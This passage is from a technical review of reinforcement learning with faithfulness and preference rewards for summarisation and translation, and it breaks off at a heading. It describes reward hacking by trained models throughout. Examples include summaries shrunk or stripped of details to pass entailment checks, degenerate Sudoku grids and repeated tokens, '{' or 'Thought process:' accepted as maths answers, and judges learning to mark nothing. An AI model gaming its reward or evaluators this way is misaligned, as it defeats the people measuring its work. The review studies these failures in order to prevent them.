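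The reward does not measure coverage, and it has no length correction like the one in Pasunuru and Bansal's Entail reward. Only the anchor model discourages summaries that are faithful but nearly empty. How well it does so depends on α, because the policy that maximises this reward gives each summary a probability proportional to

probability under the anchor model × p^((1 − α)/α).

The exponent is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 0.2. Suppose the anchor model gives a detailed summary a probability of 40% and a vaguer one 4%, while the classifier gives them entailment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95. The vaguer summary is then 32 times as likely as the detailed one when α is 0.1, but only 1.3 times as likely when α is 0.2.

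Roit and colleagues started with T5 models trained to predict the reference summaries. They then trained the policy together with a value network for 20,000 steps, keeping the policy fixed for the first 5,000 so that the value network could learn to predict rewards. Training was more stable when they applied the KL penalty as a single total for the whole summary. The reinforcement learning stage used no reference summaries, so it could also run on articles without them.

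Roit et al. (2023) report two variants. RLEF-L has a low KL weight (α = 0.1) and samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. RLEF-H has a higher weight (α = 0.2) and a temperature of 0.3, which concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens. The higher weight and the lower temperature both keep RLEF-H closer to the anchor model, so comparing the two variants cannot isolate the effect of α.

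### Why they chose XSum

Roit and colleagues chose XSum because they wanted a dataset that teaches models to hallucinate. An XSum reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article and the source is the rest of the article, so anything the journalist stated only in the opening sentence is missing from the source. They cite an estimate that the source entails only about 20% of the references, and their own raters found 23.6% fully attributable to the article.

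The classifier accepted 60% of the references in the training set, a much higher share than the raters accepted. If the references that the raters saw are typical, at least 36 in every 100 references would pass the classifier but fail a human check.

### What the raters confirmed

The human evaluation covered 100 test articles, with three raters for each summary. They answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the summary was understandable, was fully supported by the article, captured the main idea, and avoided unnecessary detail. Their instructions were to answer "no" for even a slight fault.

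These results are for the largest models, which have 11 billion parameters. "Filtered" is a model trained in the ordinary way on only the references that the classifier accepted.

| Training | Entailment score | Q² | Attributable (raters) | Main idea (raters) | Concise (raters) | ROUGE-L | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 41.1 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 37.6 | 21.7 |
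| Filtered | 74.5 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 36.2 | 20.7 |
| RLEF-L | 94.7 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 34.8 | 17.7 |
| RLEF-H | 83.2 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 20.1 |

RLEF-L's entailment score was 30.7 points higher than the supervised model's, and its attribution score from raters was 29.3 points higher. The proxy and the quality it stands for rose together, so this is not reward hacking by the usual definition. RLEF-L's summaries were more than twice as likely as the references to be attributable.

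The entailment score implies that about one RLEF-L summary in 20 contains something unsupported, but the raters' figure implies more than two in five. At least 38% of the summaries must have satisfied the classifier and failed the raters. The gap between the two scores was already 36.6 points for the supervised model, and reward training widened it slightly, to 38.1.

The close match between the two gains may also be partly luck. For RLEF-H, the entailment score rose by 19.2 points and the raters' figure by 11.7, while for the filtered model they rose by 10.6 and 4.0. A rise in the entailment score therefore predicts that people will see an improvement, but not its size.

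With 300 ratings per system, the margin of error on attribution is about 5 points either way. The true margin is probably somewhat larger, because the calculation treats the three ratings of each summary as independent. RLEF-L's lead is far larger than this margin, but the filtered model's lead over the supervised model could be chance.

The same classifier supplied the reward, selected the filtered training data and produced the entailment score. Roit and colleagues therefore also reported a second automatic measure, *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021), a question-based score developed for dialogue systems. Like QAGS, it compares answers based on the output with answers based on the source. Q² rose from 41.1 to 54.8 for RLEF-L, and it ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did. But it is only partly independent of the reward, because it uses an entailment model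 to compare the answers. It is also weaker on this kind of text, ranking supported above unsupported text 68.7% and 70.9% of the time on the two sets of XSum summaries in *TRUE*.

### Shorter and less specific summaries

To see how the reward changed the text, Roit and colleagues followed RLEF-H's summaries of 200 articles through training. They studied 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed between consecutive saved versions of the model, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 cases, the new summary dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a cause. In 13, it replaced something specific with something more general. For example, one summary first said that two astronauts had landed in Florida, and later that they had returned to Earth. In 16, the summary made a different claim about the event, and in 8 it replaced a person or thing with another. Some cases fall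 into more than one category.

In one case of omission, two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. The later version left out the suspected offence and also gave the boy's age as four.

This reward favours leaving out details, because an extra detail can make the summary fail the entailment check and earns nothing if it is correct. RLEF-L's summaries were four tokens shorter on average than the supervised model's, and Roit and colleagues found that lowering the KL weight generally made summaries shorter.

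Maynez and colleagues had warned that a policy could exploit such a reward by copying a sentence from the article. Under RLEF-L, the share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the average length of copied passages stayed at about one word, so the policy was not copying whole sentences.

Raters judged 61.0% of RLEF-L's shorter summaries to be concise, compared with 35.0% of the supervised model's, and found the main idea in 78.0%, compared with 61.6%. They found almost all the summaries from both models understandable. Roit and colleagues were surprised that training for faithfulness had also improved conciseness and coverage of the main idea.

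The wording of the questions explains some of this. The guidelines define a concise summary as one without details beyond the key information, so omitting them can only help. Raters are also instructed to answer "no" to the main-idea question if errors in key details make the main idea unrecoverable, so a more accurate summary would score higher there too. None of the four questions penalises a summary for leaving out a secondary fact that a reader would have wanted. This may matter little for a one-sentence news summary, but it would matter more for a medical report or the minutes of a meeting.

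Roit and colleagues trained models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters using the RLEF-H settings. The two larger models changed the length of their summaries only slightly, but the smallest raised its entailment score by writing summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues describe this as "hacking" the reward. They suggest that size matters because a larger policy may be better at satisfying both parts of the reward, and a larger anchor model may be better at assigning low probability to uninformative summaries.

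If the second explanation is right, a small policy would benefit from being anchored to a larger model. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) proposed such an objective in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, though their main purpose was to make small models imitate large ones. The objective penalises the small model for differing from a larger teacher, instead of from its own starting point, and adds a reward for the quality that the teacher lacks. They applied it to hallucination in summaries.

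Using several classifiers does not solve the length problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a 770-million-parameter summariser on XSum with an entailment reward that combined the scores of five classifiers. Combining scores helps when one classifier makes a mistake that the others do not, but these five had similar error patterns, and the summaries still became too short.

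### The errors that the classifier accepted

By majority vote, raters found 39 of RLEF-L's 100 summaries not fully attributable. Roit and colleagues examined the phrases the raters marked and found that the fault in 28 of the 39 was a small addition, usually a personal name, number, place or job title. Five summaries contradicted the article, and five contained major hallucinations.

One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues accept that the title was correct, which would make the summary factual but not faithful. Their classifier accepted most of the 28 summaries that added small details that weren't in the article. They suspect that it relies on knowledge from its own training, and so doesn't detect that the article lacks the information.

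A classifier that gives one verdict on a whole text also has trouble detecting small errors. One text in *TRUE* calls "philately" a French word, but its source says it is the English version of the French word "philatélie". The three best automatic measures, including this classifier, all misjudged the text.

Some disagreements between classifiers and people come from errors in the human labels. Among 80 texts where the three best measures in *TRUE* all disagreed with the human label, the label was wrong in 35. But in a random sample of 100 texts, only 10 labels were wrong, so rater error is unlikely to account for most of a 38-point gap.

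The reward does little to correct an error that the classifier accepts. Suppose p is 0.95 with an unsupported job title and 0.99 without it. Under the formula for the best policy with α at 0.1, removing the title multiplies the summary's relative probability by (0.99/0.95)⁹, or about 1.45. If the anchor model makes the version with the title more than 1.45 times as probable as the version without it, the trained policy will still give the version with the title the higher probability. The anchor model was trained on references full of such additions, so a ratio this large is quite likely. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reduce errors that the classifier fails to detect.

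### Comparison with human preferences

A reward can come from a model that predicts which of two summaries people would prefer, instead of from entailment. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser this way on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries by their authors. Such rewards can also be over-optimised. Collecting the preferences is expensive and has to be repeated for each new task, while entailment classifiers are available ready-made.

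Roit and colleagues trained RLEF-L on the same posts and compared its summaries with those Stiennon and colleagues had published. They also tested the models on CNN/DailyMail articles without further training.

| Training | TL;DR entailment | TL;DR Q² | TL;DR length (tokens) | CNN/DailyMail entailment | CNN/DailyMail Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 94.1 | 74.3 | 27.7 | 92.5 | 69.5 |
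| RLEF-L | 99.4 | 77.6 | 26.6 | 95.0 | 71.1 |
| Human preferences | 94.6 | 74.2 | 37.1 | 91.5 | 70.4 |

RLEF-L has the highest scores throughout, but this is weak evidence that its summaries are more accurate. Its entailment score again comes from the classifier used to train it, and nobody rated these summaries by hand. The supervised model already scored 94.1 on TL;DR, which left little room for improvement. The human-preference model's summaries were also about ten tokens longer. A longer summary contains more claims, any of which can fail the check, and the people whose preferences shaped the model may have valued the extra information.

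### Other uses of the same signal

An entailment classifier can also be used in training without reinforcement learning, through filtering or control codes. Filtering discards the training examples whose reference summaries the classifier rejects. The control-code method keeps all the examples but adds a phrase to the start of each article stating whether the classifier accepted its reference summary. At inference, every article starts with the phrase for accepted summaries.

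On XSum, control codes raised the entailment score from 63.9 to 71.6 without lowering ROUGE-L. Filtering raised it to 74.5, still far below RLEF-L's 94.7. Both methods train only on human-written summaries, so the model never gets classifier feedback on its own mistakes.

The classifier's leniency also directly limits filtering. The filter kept 60% of the XSum references, but only about 24% of all references are attributable. Even if it kept every attributable reference, only about 40% of the filtered training data would be attributable. RLEF-L used the same classifier, and well over 40% of its summaries were attributable.

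*Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) tested filtering and control codes on BBC articles in 45 languages. Its classifier accepted 28% of the reference summaries in Punjabi, 69% in Japanese and 41% on average. People then rated summaries of 100 articles in each language. They found 44% of the ordinary model's summaries attributable, compared with 52% for the best filtered model and 47% to 49% for the models with control codes. The best filtered model's summaries were only slightly shorter than the ordinary model's, and raters also found them more informative.

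Filtering accounts for only part of that gain. Aharoni and colleagues also used the classifier to choose which saved version of each model to keep, which led them to keep versions from earlier in training. For the ordinary model, trained without filtering, this raised attribution from 44% to 47%. They also trained a model on a random selection of examples, equal in number to the filtered set, and the entailment score rose from 64.4 to 69.6. A filtered model chosen in the same way reached 72.2. So some of the apparent benefit of filtering came from training less on unreliable references.

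Contrastive reward learning comes closer to reinforcement learning, because it scores summaries that a model has written. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, generated several candidate summaries for each article and ranked them with an automatic faithfulness score. Training then made the summariser's own probabilities follow the same order. For each pair in which the score ranks candidate i above candidate j, the loss is

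max( 0, f(j) − f(i) + difference in rank ),

where f is the candidate's log-probability, adjusted for its length. Suppose two neighbouring candidates have f values of −0.9 for the better one and −0.6 for the worse. The loss is −0.6 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.3, and it reaches zero only when the better candidate leads by 1. Chern and colleagues added the next-token loss on the reference. The candidates came from an existing model, so the summariser could not drift towards strange texts that happened to score well, as it can when it learns from its own new samples.

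They tried two scores that measure how well the article supports the summary. BARTScore is the log-probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article. DAE scores the support for each grammatical link between words in the summary and takes the lowest score. For comparison, they trained a third model with candidates ranked by ROUGE. They trained each model on only 1,000 articles per dataset.

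| Ranking by | XSum factual (human) | XSum ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail factual (human) | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 38% | 38.8 | 76% | 42.3 |
| BARTScore | 51% | 33.5 | 99% | 36.6 |
| DAE | 50% | 36.6 | 99% | 38.2 |

"Factual" here means that the article contains all the information in the summary. The gains are large, and coherence and relevance stayed about the same. But the human evaluation did not include a model trained only on next-token prediction, so some of the difference could come from harm done by ranking with ROUGE. Chern and colleagues also did not measure how much the summaries copied from the articles. Copying could explain much of the rise to 99% on CNN/DailyMail, where copying whole sentences is easy. They left a direct comparison with reinforcement learning to future work.

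All of these methods score a complete summary. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, criticise RLEF for giving its entailment reward only at the end, because feedback on each token would be more precise. An ordinary entailment classifier cannot provide this, because it is designed for complete sentences. They trained a small classifier to judge unfinished text, which counts as entailed if some sensible continuation would make the whole text entailed.

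So far, they have used entailment to guide a model as it writes, not to train one. Whenever a possible next token would bring the entailment probability p below 0.5, the program lowers that token's raw score in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)). If an article is about a goalkeeper called Nicky, for example, the penalty makes the model less likely to write "Jeremy".

On XSum, this raised the share of supported sentences from 81.5% to 87.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 76.2% to 82.4%, slightly better than the larger model without guidance. These figures come from a different classifier than the one that guided the writing, which avoids one weakness of RLEF's entailment score, but there was no human evaluation. Harary and colleagues suggest using their classifier for token-level rewards in training. It would need to be more reliable at the start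 of a sentence, since its F1 score for detecting unsupported text was only 27 when it had seen less than a third of the sentence.

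## Experiments that show how a learned reward is exploited (2020 to 2023)

Researchers usually choose a metric as a reward because its scores agree with human judgements of existing outputs. This agreement is weak evidence that the metric will work in training. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those the metric scores too highly. The policy therefore moves towards outputs that were rare in the data used to test the metric. An error that affects one test example in a thousand barely changes the metric's measured accuracy, but a policy can learn to trigger it almost every time.

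Experiments from 2020 to 2023 measured this effect with learned rewards, which come from a model trained on examples of good and bad outputs.

### Five hundred wrong labels in a million

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) used Sudoku as a text-generation task because a program can check every answer. In a valid grid, no digit appears twice in any row, column or 3×3 box. The text generator received the first 36 to 80 of the 81 cells, row by row, and had to write the rest.

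The reward model learned to recognise valid grids from a million examples, half of them labelled valid. The examples labelled valid included 500 invalid grids, which were the only examples that ended in 7. The design imitates annotators who consistently misjudge one rare kind of text.

The reward model was 99.3% accurate on its test set, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. The test set could not reveal this flaw because its labels contained the same error. About 25 of its 50,000 examples would be mislabelled grids ending in 7, and accepting them counted as correct.

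A generator with ordinary likelihood training produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The reward for reinforcement learning was the estimated probability that a grid was valid. The average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80% of the grids were valid, but the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout training. About 85% of the grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the references.

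The set-up made exploitation likely. Pang and colleagues included a KL penalty, but they chose the penalty strength that gave the highest reward, and both models were tiny. The experiment shows that an error in 0.05% of the labels can ruin training, but it does not show that this usually happens.

### Features that go along with quality

In another version, all the labels were correct. The examples were 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. Nine random digits contain no repeats with a probability of only 9!/9⁹, or about 0.1%, so a repeat among the last nine digits was enough to identify 99.9% of the invalid grids. The reward model reached 99.9% accuracy, but relied heavily on this shortcut. These are the outputs from the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning:

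| Output | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine digits | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with a repeat there | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Only 6.6% of the grids were valid. Once the last nine digits were all different, getting the rest of the grid right raised the average reward by just 0.016.

A learned reward was also exploited in Chinese-to-English translation. Experts had marked the errors in a large set of translations, and a model learned from these marks to estimate the probability that each token was correct. The experts had marked "..." as correct in 98.3% of cases, presumably because an ellipsis is seldom an error. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing "..." rose to more than three quarters. BLEU was 23.1 before this training and never exceeded 21.0 after it.

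In another run the policy favoured the word "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the tokens in the experts' data and was correct about 95% of the time. It generated a statement that countries had been able to "conduct the evidence" of a virus. A third run produced "in accordance with" unusually often. Banning one such expression might therefore only lead the policy to overuse another.

### Outputs that the reward model has never seen

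A reward model can also fail on outputs unlike any in its training data. Pang and colleagues trained one only on grids ending in 1. It was 96.5% accurate on similar grids and wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid ones. When the invalid grids ended in another digit, it accepted 659 of 1,000. Reinforcement learning again raised the reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid.

They found a comparable gap in summarisation. The task was to write a summary that agreed with every article in a group, and the reward came from a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer. The classifier's labelling of these summaries as faithful may even have been correct, so better faithfulness labels would not solve this problem.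 Roit and colleagues' smallest summariser also shortened its summaries, though less drastically.

In the last example, the reward for translation from German was BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, meaning that over 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats. For long source texts, highly repetitive translations had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for translations with little repetition. Reinforcement learning raised the BLEURT score on the whole test set from 63.9 to 65.5, but long translations became increasingly repetitive.

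Pang and colleagues distinguish three causes of these failures:

- systematic errors in the labels, as with the grids ending in 7;
- correct labels in a sample where some irrelevant feature goes along with quality, as with "...";
- covariate shift, in which the policy produces a kind of output that the labelled data did not cover, as with the two-token summaries.

### Why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

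A flaw matters only if the policy comes across it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using other language models as judges. Some judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each such pattern, Lyu and colleagues calculated its exposure before training:

exposure = share of outputs with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts × outputs per training step.

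With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of outputs and passes 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.2% and passes 90% of the time earns about 0.5. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but that was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of them.

A judge's accuracy on existing answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, one was 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%, but on hard problems policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

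Such patterns dominated only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples to introduce them. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The fine-tuned model exploited the reward only on hard problems, where a trick may be the only rewarded answer in its group and therefore receives a large advantage.

### Human preference under stronger optimisation

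In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation by training a series of policies against an early version of their model of human preferences. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Human readers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

With light optimisation, people preferred the policy's summaries more often. As optimisation continued, they preferred them less often, although the reward model predicted that preference would keep rising. Eventually, people tended to prefer summaries that the reward model scored lower. People judged overall quality, so the experiment doesn't show how accuracy changed. They still preferred summaries optimised for the reward model to those optimised for ROUGE, which measures word overlap.

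### The curves of Gao et al.

Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a model. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the result with the gold model.

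They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and R is zero for the starting policy. α reflects the gain from optimising the proxy, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and are fitted separately for each method. The formula for reinforcement learning does not hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

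Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4 for reinforcement learning:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 400 | 20.0 | −4.0 |

The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5 here. The gain falls to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that, the policy is worse than before training. The proxy score continues to rise roughly in proportion to d, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

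Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so a policy could move further before its gold score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters rose less than that of one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to outputs outside the proxy's training data, a problem Pang and colleagues call covariate shift.

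One question in the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, the top answer described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, so single questions do not follow the curve closely.

The synthetic gold model defines quality in this set-up, so the labels contain no human mistakes, and the experiment leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what people want. The gold model scores how well a response follows an instruction, not whether it is true. The curves therefore describe one source of error in human-preference training, and their numbers don't transfer directly to an entailment reward.

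Later work supports the general shape of the reinforcement learning curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add the amount of preference data to the law. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, they report that the extended law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

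### Shallow cues in factuality metrics

Metrics designed for factual accuracy have similar weaknesses. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) found that two such metrics, FactCC and DAE, correlated more strongly with copying than with human ratings of faithfulness. They measured copying by the average length of the passages that a summary takes from its article. FactCC had a correlation of 0.59 with copying and 0.36 with human ratings. For DAE, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.38.

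They also tested how often each measure picked the more faithful of two summarisation systems. The last column covers only systems that were already faithful and copied relatively little.

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Faithful, abstractive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of copying | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore copying | 85.3% | 59.2% |

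Across all systems, the two metrics looked useful but did no better than a measure of how much the summaries copied from their sources. Among the faithful, abstractive systems, they did worse than chance. A policy trained on such a metric could raise its reward by copying more, as the summariser that Chern and colleagues trained with DAE may have done.

Durmus and colleagues developed the metric in the last row. They trained it to judge faithfulness and also to discard information that would reveal how much a summary had copied. This helped considerably, but it requires knowing in advance which cue to remove.

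Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, raised factuality scores by adding phrases with no content to summaries. Appending "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document typically raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on four metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), about as much as correcting real errors did. In one extreme case, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. For most metrics, adding an unrelated sentence from the source to a faulty summary and leaving the error in place raised the score at least as much as correcting the error.

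GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate consistency, hardly reacted to the empty phrases and reliably preferred corrected summaries, but its own knowledge sometimes distorted its scores. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it encyclopedia articles altered to support a false claim, it scored a true but unsupported statement above the false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored an unsupported statement above a supported one in only 0.2% of cases. The effect is small, but it means that such a judge can confuse factuality with faithfulness.

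Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, found the opposite problem in summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers, where scores changed even though accuracy should not have. They used GPT-4o to edit the summaries in seven ways meant to preserve accuracy, such as paraphrasing or replacing words with synonyms. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on paraphrased legal summaries. A larger version of MiniCheck was fairly stable, but had trouble with negations that left the meaning unchanged. No person checked the edits, so a few may have introduced real errors.

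None of these three studies trained a policy on the metrics. They show which flaws exist, but Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a policy would exploit a flaw only if it produced text that triggers the flaw often enough. Training is more likely to lead to copying and avoiding negation than to sentences about what "the document discusses", because summarisers already copy and avoid negation.

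### How far the remedies help

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used one to keep the policy near its starting model. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that this did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty made the policy settle closer to that model, but it also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They caution that other training settings might change this result.

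In Pang and colleagues' BLEURT experiment, repetition remained a problem even with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is probably because models with ordinary training often give repetitive text a high probability, so the penalty does little to discourage it. Similarly, on XSum, staying close to the starting model preserves some of its unsupported details.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose the starting model gives one worthless output a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model scores it at 10,000. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the average reward but only about 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. The policy then earns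 a high reward without becoming more useful. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty can work. An entailment probability cannot exceed 1, which rules out this extreme case, but the Sudoku reward had the same limit and the policy still exploited it.

Early stopping has much the same effect as a KL penalty and is simpler, but developers must know when quality has peaked. The proxy score cannot show this, so they need human ratings or a metric that was not part of the reward. They also need one of these to choose the strength of a KL penalty. Early stopping works only if quality improves before it declines, which did not happen in the Sudoku experiment with the wrong labels.

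Collecting new human labels during training addresses the cause more directly. People judge the policy's latest outputs, and the reward model is trained on those judgements, so its training data now includes the kinds of output it previously lacked. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d among k rounds would add β × d × log k to the gold score if α and β stayed the same. In the example above, three rounds would add about 2.0 to the peak score of 1.79.

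That estimate is probably optimistic. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used a simulated gold model, found that over-optimisation diminished with each round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve. New labels are expensive, and they do not help if annotators repeat the systematic mistake that made the reward model wrong.

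Combining several metrics fails when they share a weakness, as the entailment classifiers used by Eisenstein and colleagues did. The XSum summaries not only got shorter but also contained fewer numbers, probably because all the classifiers could give a higher score to a summary that left out a number. Ramprasad and Wallace raised the scores of four metrics using the same empty phrases, so combining those metrics would not help either.

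Adding a second reward for something the first does not measure, such as coverage, is more promising, but the policy can exploit that too. *Core* (2024) warns that a text can reach high factual precision (the share of its claims that a checker finds supported) by stating the obvious or repeating itself. Rewarding the number of supported claims would encourage such padding unless the count excludes obvious and repeated claims.

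## Judges trained to find unsupported passages, used as rewards (2025 and 2026)

The entailment classifier that Roit and colleagues used in 2023 gave each summary a single probability, and when a summary contained a small unsupported addition, such as a job title, the classifier usually accepted it. Newer judges are language models that reason in writing about a text and then mark the passages that the source does not support. A judge that has to examine each passage should be less likely to miss a small addition, and people can see which passages it marked. Researchers train these judges by reinforcement learning too, so they now have to get two rewards right, one for the judge and one for the text generator that learns from it.

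Several of these judges were trained on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that language models wrote from source documents. People marked the unsupported passages in the responses, which cover summarisation, question answering and data-to-text (describing structured data, such as a restaurant's listing, in prose).

### A reward for marking the right passage

*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on RAGTruth with GRPO. The reward is span F1, which measures the overlap between the characters the judge marks and those people marked. If people marked 20 characters and the judge marks 40, including those 20, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If neither marked anything, the reward is 1.

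This reward gives an empty list full reward on a faithful text, but a judge that finds the error in a faulty text still loses credit if it marks too much or too little. Su and colleagues found that empty lists therefore received higher advantages on average, whether or not they were correct.

In a constructed example of how this happens, the judge produces four outputs for a faithful text and four for a faulty one. The example calculates advantages as in the original version of GRPO, which divides by the spread of each group's rewards.

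| Text | Judge's output | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | marks nothing (three outputs) | 1 | +0.58 each | +0.29 each |
| Faithful | marks a passage | 0 | −1.73 | −0.87 |
| Faulty | marks nothing | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Faulty | marks the wrong passage | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Faulty | marks part of the right passage | 0.4 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Faulty | marks most of the right passage | 0.8 | +1.51 | +1.51 |

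For both texts, the judge decides correctly in three out of four cases whether there is an error. Yet the average advantage is +0.21 for marking nothing and −0.21 for marking something. If the reward depended only on the yes-or-no verdict, both averages would be zero.

During training, the judge's precision stayed high while its recall gradually fell, which Su and colleagues call reward hacking. Lowering the reward for a correct empty list would not help, because dividing by the spread cancels the change. Su and colleagues instead multiplied all advantages on faithful texts by 0.5. In the example, this brings both averages to within 0.01 of zero.

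A judge with 7 billion parameters reached an average span F1 across the three tasks of 50.1 with ordinary training on the marked passages, 54.2 with GRPO and 55.9 with the correction. The correction raised recall from 47.3 to 51.2 and lowered precision from 64.9 to 62.9. OpenAI's o3, which was not trained specifically for the task, scored 51.2. The best judge, with 14 billion parameters, scored 58.3, so it often marked different passages from those people marked. *SOPO* (2026) keeps the span F1 reward but averages it over several turns, to encourage the judge to correct its mistakes early.

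### A reward for explaining the verdict

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge that explains its verdict in prose instead of marking passages. The judge reads a document and one claim, and can earn one point each for the correct verdict, a useful explanation and the right format.

No simple rule can score a free-form explanation, so Si and colleagues test whether it helps a weaker model. An untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model reads the document, the claim and the explanation, and the judge earns a point if Llama reaches the correct verdict. Suppose the claim is that a museum opens on Monday, but the document says it is closed that day. An explanation that identifies the conflict would probably earn the point, but so might one that only states that the claim is false. If the claim is easy enough for Llama to judge without help, even a useless explanation could earn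 the point.

The trained judge, also with 8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 86.4 on 12 test sets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2. It scored 82.6 without the reinforcement learning stage and 85.7 without the explanation reward. The explanation reward had a larger effect on the explanations, raising GPT-4.1's average rating of them from 84.7 to 90.4. Human evaluators found the judge's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of 120 examples and less informative in 12%, but found them less readable in 23% and more readable in 15%.

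Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with this judge and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The low cost would be useful in a reward, but Si and colleagues designed and tested their model as a detector, not as a reward.

### HARPO: faithfulness first, then writing quality

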